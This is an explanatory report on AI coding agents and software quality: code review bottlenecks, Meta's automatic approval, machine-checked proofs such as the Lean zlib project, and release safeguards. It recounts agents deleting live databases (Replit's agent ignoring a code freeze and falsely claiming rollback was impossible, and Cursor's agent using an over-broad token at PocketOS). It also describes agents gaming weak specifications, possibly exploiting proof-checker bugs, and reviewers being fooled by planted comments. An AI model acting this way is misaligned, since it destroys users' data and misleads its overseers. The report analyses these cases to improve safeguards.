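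This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Bug reports per developer are a poor measure of harm because nobody reports a security flaw until someone finds it, and a serious outage may count no more than a misplaced button. The study has no data on outages. Better automated tests could also have kept bug reports down.

Woodruff points out that Jellyfish's customers pay to measure their engineering work, so they are probably more disciplined than the average firm. Some of the delay may also come from new rules. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer said that after outages their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code. If many firms did the same around the time they adopted agents, approval would take longer even for code that was no harder to review.

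### Why eight times the code adds few releases

Other economists have found an even larger gap between code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when far fewer people were secretly using AI. These were the effects of interactive agents such as Claude Code, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

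| Stage of work | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | +741% |
| Files changed | +187% |
| Commits | +109% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +26% |
| Releases | +20% |

Agents often write wordy code, which inflates the top two rows, but wordiness can't explain why pull requests rose three times as much as releases. The release figure covers only developers who had already published releases. Claude Code's users published 29% more releases, while users of the other two agents showed no clear increase. The data covers only public projects and is a poor measure of software quality.

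Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link". Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as reviewing, and a shortage of that work limits the result. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are no use without right ones, and very high for two brands of the same petrol. They estimate 0.25 for code and the human work that follows it, which is much closer to the value for shoes.

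A simplified example shows how strong this limit is. Suppose that code and human work matter equally, and measure both as multiples of their level before agents. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. A 741% increase means 8.4 times as much code. Since 8.4³ is about 593, the code term shrinks from ½ to less than 0.001, while the work term remains ½. The sum is 0.501, which gives an output of 1.26.

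| Code | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | +21% |
| 8.4 times | Unchanged | +25.9% |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | +26.0% |
| 8.4 times | 2 times | +151% |

Doubling the amount of code brings most of the gain possible from producing more code, and even unlimited code adds almost nothing beyond that. Doubling the human work, or making people twice as effective at it, adds far more.

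Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but Demirer and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.75 for code, which means unlimited code could raise output by up to 59% in a single stage. Their model has five stages after coding, and each one reduces the gain. It predicts that an 8.4-fold increase in code would raise releases by only about 9% after all five, less than half the 20% they measured. They fitted the model to data on autocomplete, an older tool that only speeds up typing. Agents do better than the model predicts at several stages, probably because they also help with later work.

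Chen and Stratton's own model leads to a similar conclusion. According to Woodruff, it predicts that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A five-year forecast about AI deserves little trust, but the gap shows how much firms stand to gain from faster review. In O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, says that review, verification and security now slow her team more than writing code does.

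### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review better and more cheaply than people. Human reviewers usually read only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the surrounding files, the tests and the history of each function, then write and test a fix at any hour. Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to answer. He wants to end *mandatory* human review for everything else, including ordinary features and bug fixes.

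He also argues that human review of agents' code doesn't work. Reviewers have too much code to read, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, and the team wrongly believes it has a safeguard.

Chen and Stratton's data strongly supports the point about volume but not the claim about empty approvals, since comments per change rose by more than a third. Monperrus bases that claim on a 2015 paper about Microsoft, written long before coding agents. A recent survey by the publisher LeadDev also supports it. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports that 58% of respondents understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

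The evidence that agents review well is weaker than Monperrus suggests. He relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can write patches rather than review them. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. His two main studies of review quality date from 2022 and 2023. He may still be right, since current models are much better than the ones in those studies, but the studies don't show it.

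In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Monperrus answers several objections, including that only humans can judge whether a change suits a system's long-term design. He replies that design documents and separate design meetings are better places for that judgment, since reviewers mostly comment on smaller things. Bacchelli and Bird's comment counts support this last point.

Others worry that nobody will be accountable for a change that an agent approved. Monperrus compares agent review to automated tests, which already block or allow releases without a named person behind each result. But a test checks conditions that people wrote in advance, while a reviewing agent makes a judgement. When that judgement is wrong, a customer who has lost money will expect a person or a company to take responsibility.

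An attacker could also hide instructions for the reviewing agent in the code, such as a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the file. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem. It matters most for open-source projects, where strangers submit changes.

His answer on learning is the least convincing. He says agents can explain any file on request, often better than a busy colleague would, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to prompt. Explanations on request are useful, but only to people who know what to ask. If Ben has never heard that the invoice feature rounds tax differently for business customers, he won't ask about it before changing the tax code.

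Woodruff worries about the pressure to save time. A firm can speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by letting a model approve more changes. Both reduce the average time to approval, so a manager who watches only that number can't tell which the firm has done until something breaks.

### How many faults AI reviewers catch

AI review is already common. *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's claims that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one review in five. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing.

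These reviewers do find real faults. One of Bun's reviewing agents caught a memory error that the compiler had accepted, and the security firm Hacktron's AI found serious flaws in vinext overnight. But a team can't work out from such successes what share of faults an AI reviewer misses. Monperrus himself lists this as an open question and calls for a comparison of agents and people on changes with known faults. Boehm and Basili reported in 2001 that human reviews caught between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%.

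A team can measure its AI reviewer by planting faults, much as mutation testing does to measure tests. If it plants 50 faults in 1,000 pull requests and the reviewer finds 40, recall is 80%. False alarms also take up people's time, because 74% of LeadDev's respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. If the reviewer also raises 360 false alarms and a person needs five minutes to check each of the 400 comments, checking takes 33 hours, or 50 minutes for each real fault. Reading all 1,000 pull requests at half an hour each would take 500 hours. A reviewer whose comments are wrong nine times out of ten can therefore still save a lot of work, as long as the team can tolerate the ten faults it missed.

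Monperrus proposes reducing the misses by having several agents review each change and requiring all of them to approve it. How well this works depends on how different the agents are. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If they run the same model, and 15% of all faults are of kinds that this model never notices, each still misses 20% but together they miss about 15%, so the second reviewer adds very little.

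The same problem arises when an agent reviews its own code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. The analyst Paul Nashawaty told Kerner that he would not let the agent that wrote the code make the final judgment on it. Many of these organisations also have people check the code, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code.

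### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta has tried something close to Monperrus's proposal on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more lines than a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes a month. These figures imply about three times as many lines per developer. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth in changes to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes that someone reviewed within 24 hours fell.

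Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. A change that an agent has written goes through several steps:

1. RADAR excludes sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. The agent must have been working from an approved set of instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. Those instructions must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.
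2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Normally only the safest 20% of changes continue, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.
3. An AI reviewer reads the change. It approves only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as added tests or tidier code, and if it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or more.
4. The approved change waits for a while before it joins the main code, so that a person can still reject it.

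If a change fails at any step, a person reviews it. For changes made by a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere, people at Meta approve the rule once, and RADAR then accepts each change the rule produces. The default limit is much stricter for code that people write, and only the safest 5% of changes qualify.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate.

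These rates don't show that the AI reviewer is better than people, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. In an example Adams and colleagues give of how well the statistical model can sort changes, the riskiest 10% contain 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents, 60 are among the riskiest 10,000 and 40 among the other 90,000, so the riskier group's incident rate is more than 13 times as high before any review. RADAR's stricter limits would widen the gap. To compare the reviewers fairly, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to people.

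However, Meta only needs to know which changes can safely skip human review, and the AI reviewer doesn't have to be better than people for that. The very low incident rate is good evidence that RADAR picks these changes well. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though such judgements are hard to make fairly in hindsight.

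The time saved is less certain. Changes that no person reviewed had a median review time 35% shorter than changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a fall of 100% would bring it to zero. It may mean that changes with human reviewers took more than three times as long. The changes that no person reviewed were also simpler than average, so people would have reviewed them fairly quickly anyway. Removing them from the queue gives reviewers more time for difficult changes, but those still take as long to understand.

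### Choosing what people still read

Like Monperrus and Meta, CodeRabbit leaves the riskiest changes to people. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. He would send changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that part of the system, whoever wrote the code. This fits the distinction between labour and damage. A change that could charge thousands of customers twice is worth an hour of an expert's time, but a change to the colour of a button is not.

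It is hard to tell which changes are risky. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what else a change might affect. Meta has a model trained on its own incidents, which few companies could match. Many don't keep the records needed to train one. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, while 30% said theirs track token use.

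A smaller team can start by having people read a weekly random sample of the changes that agents approved without human review. If they read 300 changes and find no serious faults, the share of agent-approved changes with a serious fault is very probably below 1%, assuming the reviewers would have noticed one. That rate may be low enough for changes to page layouts and far too high for changes to payments, so the team should sample the two separately. Reviewers also learn about parts of the system they would otherwise never see.

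## A compression library proved correct by machine

A team that reads 300 changes and finds no serious fault knows that such faults are rare, but it can't be sure about the next change. Formal verification can rule a fault out completely if the fault is exactly defined. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program does it for every possible input. A program called a proof assistant checks the proof and accepts it only if each step follows from the earlier ones.

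### Twenty person-years of proof

Programmers rarely used this method because the proofs took so much labour. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system's kernel, the part that controls which memory and devices each program may use. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified seL4, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code when it was first completed in 2009. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20 more. Some of that time went into research and reusable tools, and the group thought it could do the whole job again in less than ten person-years.

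In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann calculates that the verification took 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for every line of C. Tests and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, mostly typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, and missed updates.

Kleppmann argues that for most programs, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs. Suppose a shop's payment code has a one-in-fifty chance each year of a fault that charges thousands of customers twice and costs $500,000. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, which easily justifies two days of an engineer's time to write the specification and a night of an agent's time to prove that the code meets it, but not two years of an expert's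 time.

### What the zlib theorem says

zlib is a compression library that countless programs use to make data smaller. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura reported in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Claude had converted it to Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and had proved a central property of the result. De Moura created Lean. His colleague Kim Morrison ran the experiment.

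The main theorem covers every piece of data d smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes, about a billion) and every compression level ℓ, a setting that trades speed against size:

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

In words, if you compress data and then decompress it, the decompressor reports no error and returns exactly what you started with. A test can check this for one file at a time. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different ten-byte files, so a computer testing a million a second would need 38 billion years for those alone.

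A proof can cover every possible input because it follows the program's logic instead of running it. For example, a much simpler compressor might replace each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so that `aaab` becomes (a, 3)(b, 1). An empty text comes back intact after compression and decompression. If we assume that every text of n letters does too, we can show the same for every text of n + 1 letters. Such a text is a letter x followed by n letters. If those n letters start with x, the compressor raises their first count by one, and the decompressor writes one more x. Otherwise the compressor adds (x, 1) at the front, and the decompressor writes x followed by the other n letters. Either way, the longer text comes back intact. Since this holds for the empty text, it holds for texts of one letter, then two, and so on for every length.

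The real proof needs many more steps. According to *Why Lean?* (2026), a programmer's notes on the project's repository, the version for the gzip file format combines about 15 smaller theorems. zlib assigns shorter codes to common symbols, and one part of the proof shows that no code is ever the beginning of another, whatever the data. Otherwise, if a were 0, b were 01 and c were 1, the decompressor could read 01 as either "b" or "ac".

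The main theorem alone doesn't guarantee a useful library. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it without making any file smaller. The theorem also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed files. Claude's version had to pass zlib's existing test suite as well, which is much better evidence that it handles the real format.

The accounts disagree about why there is a size limit. *Why Lean?* calls it a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand enormously. De Moura says Claude chose a number large enough to finish the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) show a later version of the theorem in which the caller chooses the limit.

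### What people and agents did

De Moura says that Claude, with no special training in proofs, needed "minimal human guidance". *Why Lean?* reports that the work ran from 19 February to 22 April 2026 and took about 660 agent sessions, which led to about 653 merged pull requests. Agents wrote the code and the proofs, while a human expert decided what to prove and worked out what was wrong when the agents got badly stuck. The specification files came to 20,606 lines.

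The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. De Moura published his on 28 February, nine days after work began, when the main theorem was already finished. Much of the remaining time went into extending the proofs and making them sturdier.

Writing the decompressor took 4 sessions, and proving it correct took 25. The proof still took about six times as much work as the programming, not far below the ratio of nine for seL4. Agents have greatly reduced the effort needed for both, but the ratio between them has changed little.

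### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack the library in April. (The post credits the library to ten agents, but de Moura mentions one. The number may come from another project, in which ten agents built a small verified language in a weekend. De Moura describes that project in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026).) The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it knew the code had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it found two other faults.

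The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. It computed that sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a program asked for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came out as 23 instead of 2⁶⁴ + 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and read data into them as if they had room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by giving a false size for its contents.

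The second fault was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives, which no proof covered. The code accepted the size recorded for a file's contents without checking it, so a tiny file with a recorded size of billions of gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the recorded size against the size of the file itself.

The lack of memory errors in the library's Lean code is only weak evidence of what the proofs achieved, because Lean manages memory automatically and such errors would be very unlikely even without the proofs. Both faults were in code that the proof either assumed was correct or didn't cover, which shows where to look for faults in a verified program.

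The proof checker can have bugs too. On 25 July, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's core checker accepted it because of a bug, and so did Nanoda, a separate checker. Three days passed before anyone identified the trick. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that made a fake proof look checked.

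Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker now looks too confident. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but an agent whose only goal is to get its proof accepted might exploit one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still considers a Lean check important evidence, but advises further tests if AI wrote the code.

### An empty list is in order

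A flawless proof of the wrong specification is a more ordinary danger. Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. An agent could write this:

```
function sort(list) {
  return [];
}
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification for every input. The proof is short, and any proof checker would accept it.

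The team might add that the result must have the same length as the input, or that it must contain the same values. The table shows why neither is enough, with 3, 1, 3 as the input:

| Result | In order | Same length | Same values | Each value as often as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
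| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missing condition is the one in the last column. For every value v,

count(v, sort(list)) = count(v, list)

Together with the requirement that the result be in order, this leaves exactly one correct answer for every list of numbers. A function could meet both requirements and still be slow, for example by trying every arrangement until it found one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

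The 2026 paper *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes the same weakness in tests of AI systems. It cites earlier work showing that a system can game a benchmark for verified code if nobody checks that the specifications are strong enough. A useful habit is to ask a second agent for the worst program that still meets the specification. This costs little and would probably have produced the empty list within seconds.

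### Proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that language models suit the task because mistakes in a proof do no harm, since the checker rejects them and the agent tries again. He also expected AI-generated code to create demand for proofs, since he would rather have an agent prove its code correct than have people review it. When he wrote, an expert still had to guide the process, and he thought full automation might be a few years away.

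A few months earlier, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) had given language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27% in Lean. Progress since then has been very fast. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than systems built specifically for such proofs.

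The same month, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) described a small decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Its programmer wanted to prove four properties of a table that the decoder builds, including that it has the right size and that every step leads to a valid entry. Several models proved them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier, and the decoder runs ten times slower than the standard one.

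Agents have since taken on much larger programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported work with the verification company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Claude still found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

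| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 |
| xv6 | An operating-system kernel | 1.6 million |
| Signal | Core cryptographic protections | Over 3 million |
| 123 libraries | Certain security properties | 180 million |

The libraries average almost 1.5 million lines of proof each, over seven times as many as seL4. Nobody has to read these proofs, though their length doesn't make them better. For xv6, people also don't have to trust most of the intermediate specifications, which are only steps towards the top-level theorem. A reviewer can concentrate on that theorem, the definitions it uses, and its assumptions, which an automatic job lists.

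The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries also concern the machine instructions that a computer runs. This avoids a common gap, where an agent translates a program into Lean and then proves something only about the translation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude formalised parts of Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it can't show that the original code is correct. Both work for a company that sells verification, but their point is valid regardless.

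### Programs with no agreed specification

zlib was an unusually suitable program to verify. Its format has a clear public standard, as de Moura acknowledges, and everybody agrees that decompression should return the original data. Most software has nothing like this. If a business customer returns half an order, a shop's refund code must follow rules that the shop may not have settled yet.

Even compilers can lack a specification. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes an attempt to build a verified compiler for Solidity, a popular language for blockchain programs. The only full definition of Solidity was the behaviour of its existing compiler. It took about 1,700 hours and about $150,000 for agents to write the second half of the new compiler, which takes a simpler language as input, and prove it correct. Nobody read or wrote any of the code, but the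 specification kept changing as the proof progressed, and people had to judge which changes were acceptable. When agents made those decisions, they tended to drift from the goal or choose something easier to prove. Paradigm now awards points to anyone who finds a difference between its definition of Solidity and the real language.

Something similar happened in the seL4 project, where the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the specification. But writing that specification had taken only about four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. This supports Kleppmann's view that a specification is far easier to write than a proof used to be, at least for people who already know what they want.

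A team also doesn't need to specify everything. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only security properties and leave most of each library's behavior unspecified. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives two rules that a team could prove about a payment system: money never disappears during a transfer, and no transaction is charged twice. The team can agree on those before it decides how refunds should work. For complicated calculations, de Moura suggests the shortcut of writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having an agent prove that a fast one always gives the same answers.

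### Keeping proofs up to date

When a program changes, its proofs may stop working, and having to repair them used to be almost as discouraging as writing them. One later change to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proofs took about a person-year. By 2015, new features and further proofs had increased the project's proof files to around 500,000 lines.

Agents do most of this work now, though not always well. *Vero*, a benchmark from August 2026, asks agents to write whole repositories of code and prove them correct. On the harder tasks, their rewrites broke working proofs or caused errors in other files. Proofs can also break when Lean's library changes. The zlib project needed 30 pull requests to replace about 129 fragile proof steps of this kind, according to *Why Lean?*.

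A broken proof takes work to repair, but it doesn't harm users as long as the team refuses to merge code until the proof works again. Unlike an outdated comment or design document, it can't go unnoticed, because the checker reports it. For example, Lorica reports that agents later made repeated changes to speed up the zlib library, and Lean rechecked the proof after each one. In one benchmark, the library compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. Other libraries are still faster, and the Lean version uses more memory, so the agents needed ordinary benchmarks as well as the proof.

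## Outages, deleted databases and the rules for releasing changes

Proofs, tests and reviews all come before a release, and some faults get past all of them. Several older practices limit the harm those faults do once the code is running:

- Staged release: a team gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong.
- Quick reversal, or rollback: operators put the previous version back within minutes instead of leaving the faulty one running until someone fixes it.
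- Backups: a company keeps copies of its data where a fault in the live system can't reach them.
- Separate test and live systems: programmers and agents try out changes on a copy that no customer depends on.
- Limited permissions: each person, program or agent can do only what its task requires.
- Approval for risky changes: a second person has to agree before anyone does something that is hard to undo, such as deleting a table of customers.

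These practices save hardly any labour, and most of them add some, so cheap code generation barely reduces their value. An agent could rewrite a shop's ordering program in a day, but it couldn't work out what a customer had ordered if the database no longer held the order. Even a perfect fix at noon doesn't help a customer who couldn't pay at eleven and bought elsewhere.

### One per cent of users for ten minutes

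Suppose a shop has a million equally active users and releases a version with a broken checkout. In one case, the team gives the version to 1% of users, notices the fault and rolls back after ten minutes. In the other, everyone gets the new version at once and the team takes an hour to restore the checkout.

| Release | Users affected | Minutes | User-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, with quick rollback | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
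| Everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 60 | 60,000,000 |

The second release does 600 times as much harm because it affects 100 times as many users for six times as long. An agent that writes the repair quickly can reduce only the time, which is the smaller factor.

A small first stage can miss rarer faults, though. If the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour, 1% of its users place about ten orders in ten minutes. A fault that spoils one order in 50 has only an 18% chance of appearing in those ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the team would need about 150 orders, which would take two and a half hours.

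Rollback restores the old code, but it doesn't restore any customer records that the new code has deleted or overwritten, so the old code will run with the damaged data.

### A freeze that the agent could ignore

Replit lets people build applications by giving instructions to an agent. SFist (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, during his 12-day experiment with the service. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first.

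It then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore databases and that every version was gone. LatestLY reproduces a later post by Lemkin saying "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. After an agent makes a serious mistake, a team shouldn't rely on it to say what data can be recovered.

The freeze existed only as an instruction, and nothing prevented an agent working on the development version from changing live data. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions. Bun's team had faced a similar choice between a style guide that people must remember and a compiler that rejects the mistake.

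Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and Masad announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said Replit already had backups that users could restore with one click.

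### Backups that disappeared with the data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups attached to it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, dates the case to 24 April 2026.

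The agent was working on PocketOS's staging system, a copy for testing changes before release. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that allowed far more than this task required. With that token, it told the hosting company Railway to delete the virtual disk that held the live data. According to Particle News' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, a digest of other outlets' reports, the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to reservations they needed that weekend.

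PocketOS had separate test and live systems, but the separation offered little protection because one token worked on both. Its recent backups were useful against a failed disk but not against a command that deleted the disk and its backups together. A copy under a different account, which the agent's token couldn't access, would have survived.

Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data, but restored it within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Particle News reports that the data came from off-site disaster backups. Railway also widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. The delay uses some storage, but it works well for agents because people can't step in within nine seconds, and two days is probably long enough for them to notice a missing database.

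Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Both could have made the mistake less likely, but if PocketOS's newest independent backup was three months old, PocketOS had also neglected a precaution that companies needed long before agents existed.

### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Amazon disputes much of what newspapers reported about its outages, including the claim that agents had much to do with them. Two incidents in December 2025 affected AWS, its cloud computing business. Amazon called them "extremely limited", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. One affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently had no effect visible to customers. Amazon's explanation at the time was "user error, not AI error", according to Tessl, a software vendor.

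In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week. The worst lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* reports that a faulty code release caused it.

Amazon then called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story, quotes a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many customers or systems. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Decoder reports that, in response, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior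 engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon's account, as reported by Fortune (2026), differs on almost every point. The company says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the meeting was a routine weekly review and that it introduced no new approval rule. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the briefing document, reported that the reference to AI had disappeared from it before the meeting.

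Which safeguard was missing depends on which account is right. If AI-assisted changes caused a run of outages, a senior engineer might have prevented some of them. If the cause was an old wiki page, accurate documentation would have helped more, because a senior engineer would have caught the bad advice only if they knew the page was wrong. OpenAI's team has automated checks for outdated pages to avoid this problem.

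Staged release and quick rollback work whether the mistake came from an agent, an engineer or a wiki. Amazon may well have used both, but the worst outage was still large.

Under the reported rule, whether a change needs senior approval also depends on the tool that helped write it, not on the harm it could do. An agent's correction to a help page would need senior approval, while an engineer's handwritten change to the checkout would not. Reviewing low-risk changes would leave senior engineers less time for the checkout. The company had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited by PC Gamer, and reviews already take longer at firms that adopt agents.

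### What DORA found about AI and failed releases

Single incidents can't show whether AI makes releases less reliable in general. The longest-running evidence comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from saving a change in the repository to running it live | Throughput |
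| Deployment frequency | How often a team releases | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that needs immediate attention | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need an immediate fix or rollback | Instability |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned responses to an incident | Instability |

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability, meaning slower delivery and more failures.

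DORA's next survey, of nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, found higher throughput among heavier users of AI, but their instability was still higher too. Effect sizes can't be compared with the previous year's because DORA had switched to standardised units, as its leader, Nathen Harvey, explained to TechTarget. The results are also limited evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode that works without direct supervision. The data are self-reported and were collected at one point in time, and DORA now describes the results as comparisons between people rather than effects of AI.

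DORA's report found no sign that instability does less damage among heavy AI users. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. These results count against the argument that failures matter less when a team can repair them quickly with AI.

Some practices were associated with better results from AI. Teams that worked in small batches, with fewer lines per change and fewer changes per release, saw their products improve more and had less friction, though individuals reported slightly smaller gains in their own effectiveness. People who frequently saved their work to the repository reported larger gains in effectiveness, and teams that frequently used rollback reported larger gains in team performance. GitHub's port used small batches, and the team kept publishing releases throughout.

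However, the report doesn't link any of the seven practices in its model to a smaller rise in instability, and it says that relying on rollback doesn't directly reduce instability. Harvey's review of the year, *DORA 2025*, says that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid". That is plausible, but the survey links good foundations only to other benefits.

### The price of an extra failure

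DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) relies on the 2025 survey, so it doesn't update these findings. It adds a way to estimate what the "instability tax" costs a company:

releases per year × change fail rate × hours to recover × cost per hour

In DORA's example, an hour of downtime costs $100,000. The last row of the table is an addition that changes only the recovery time.

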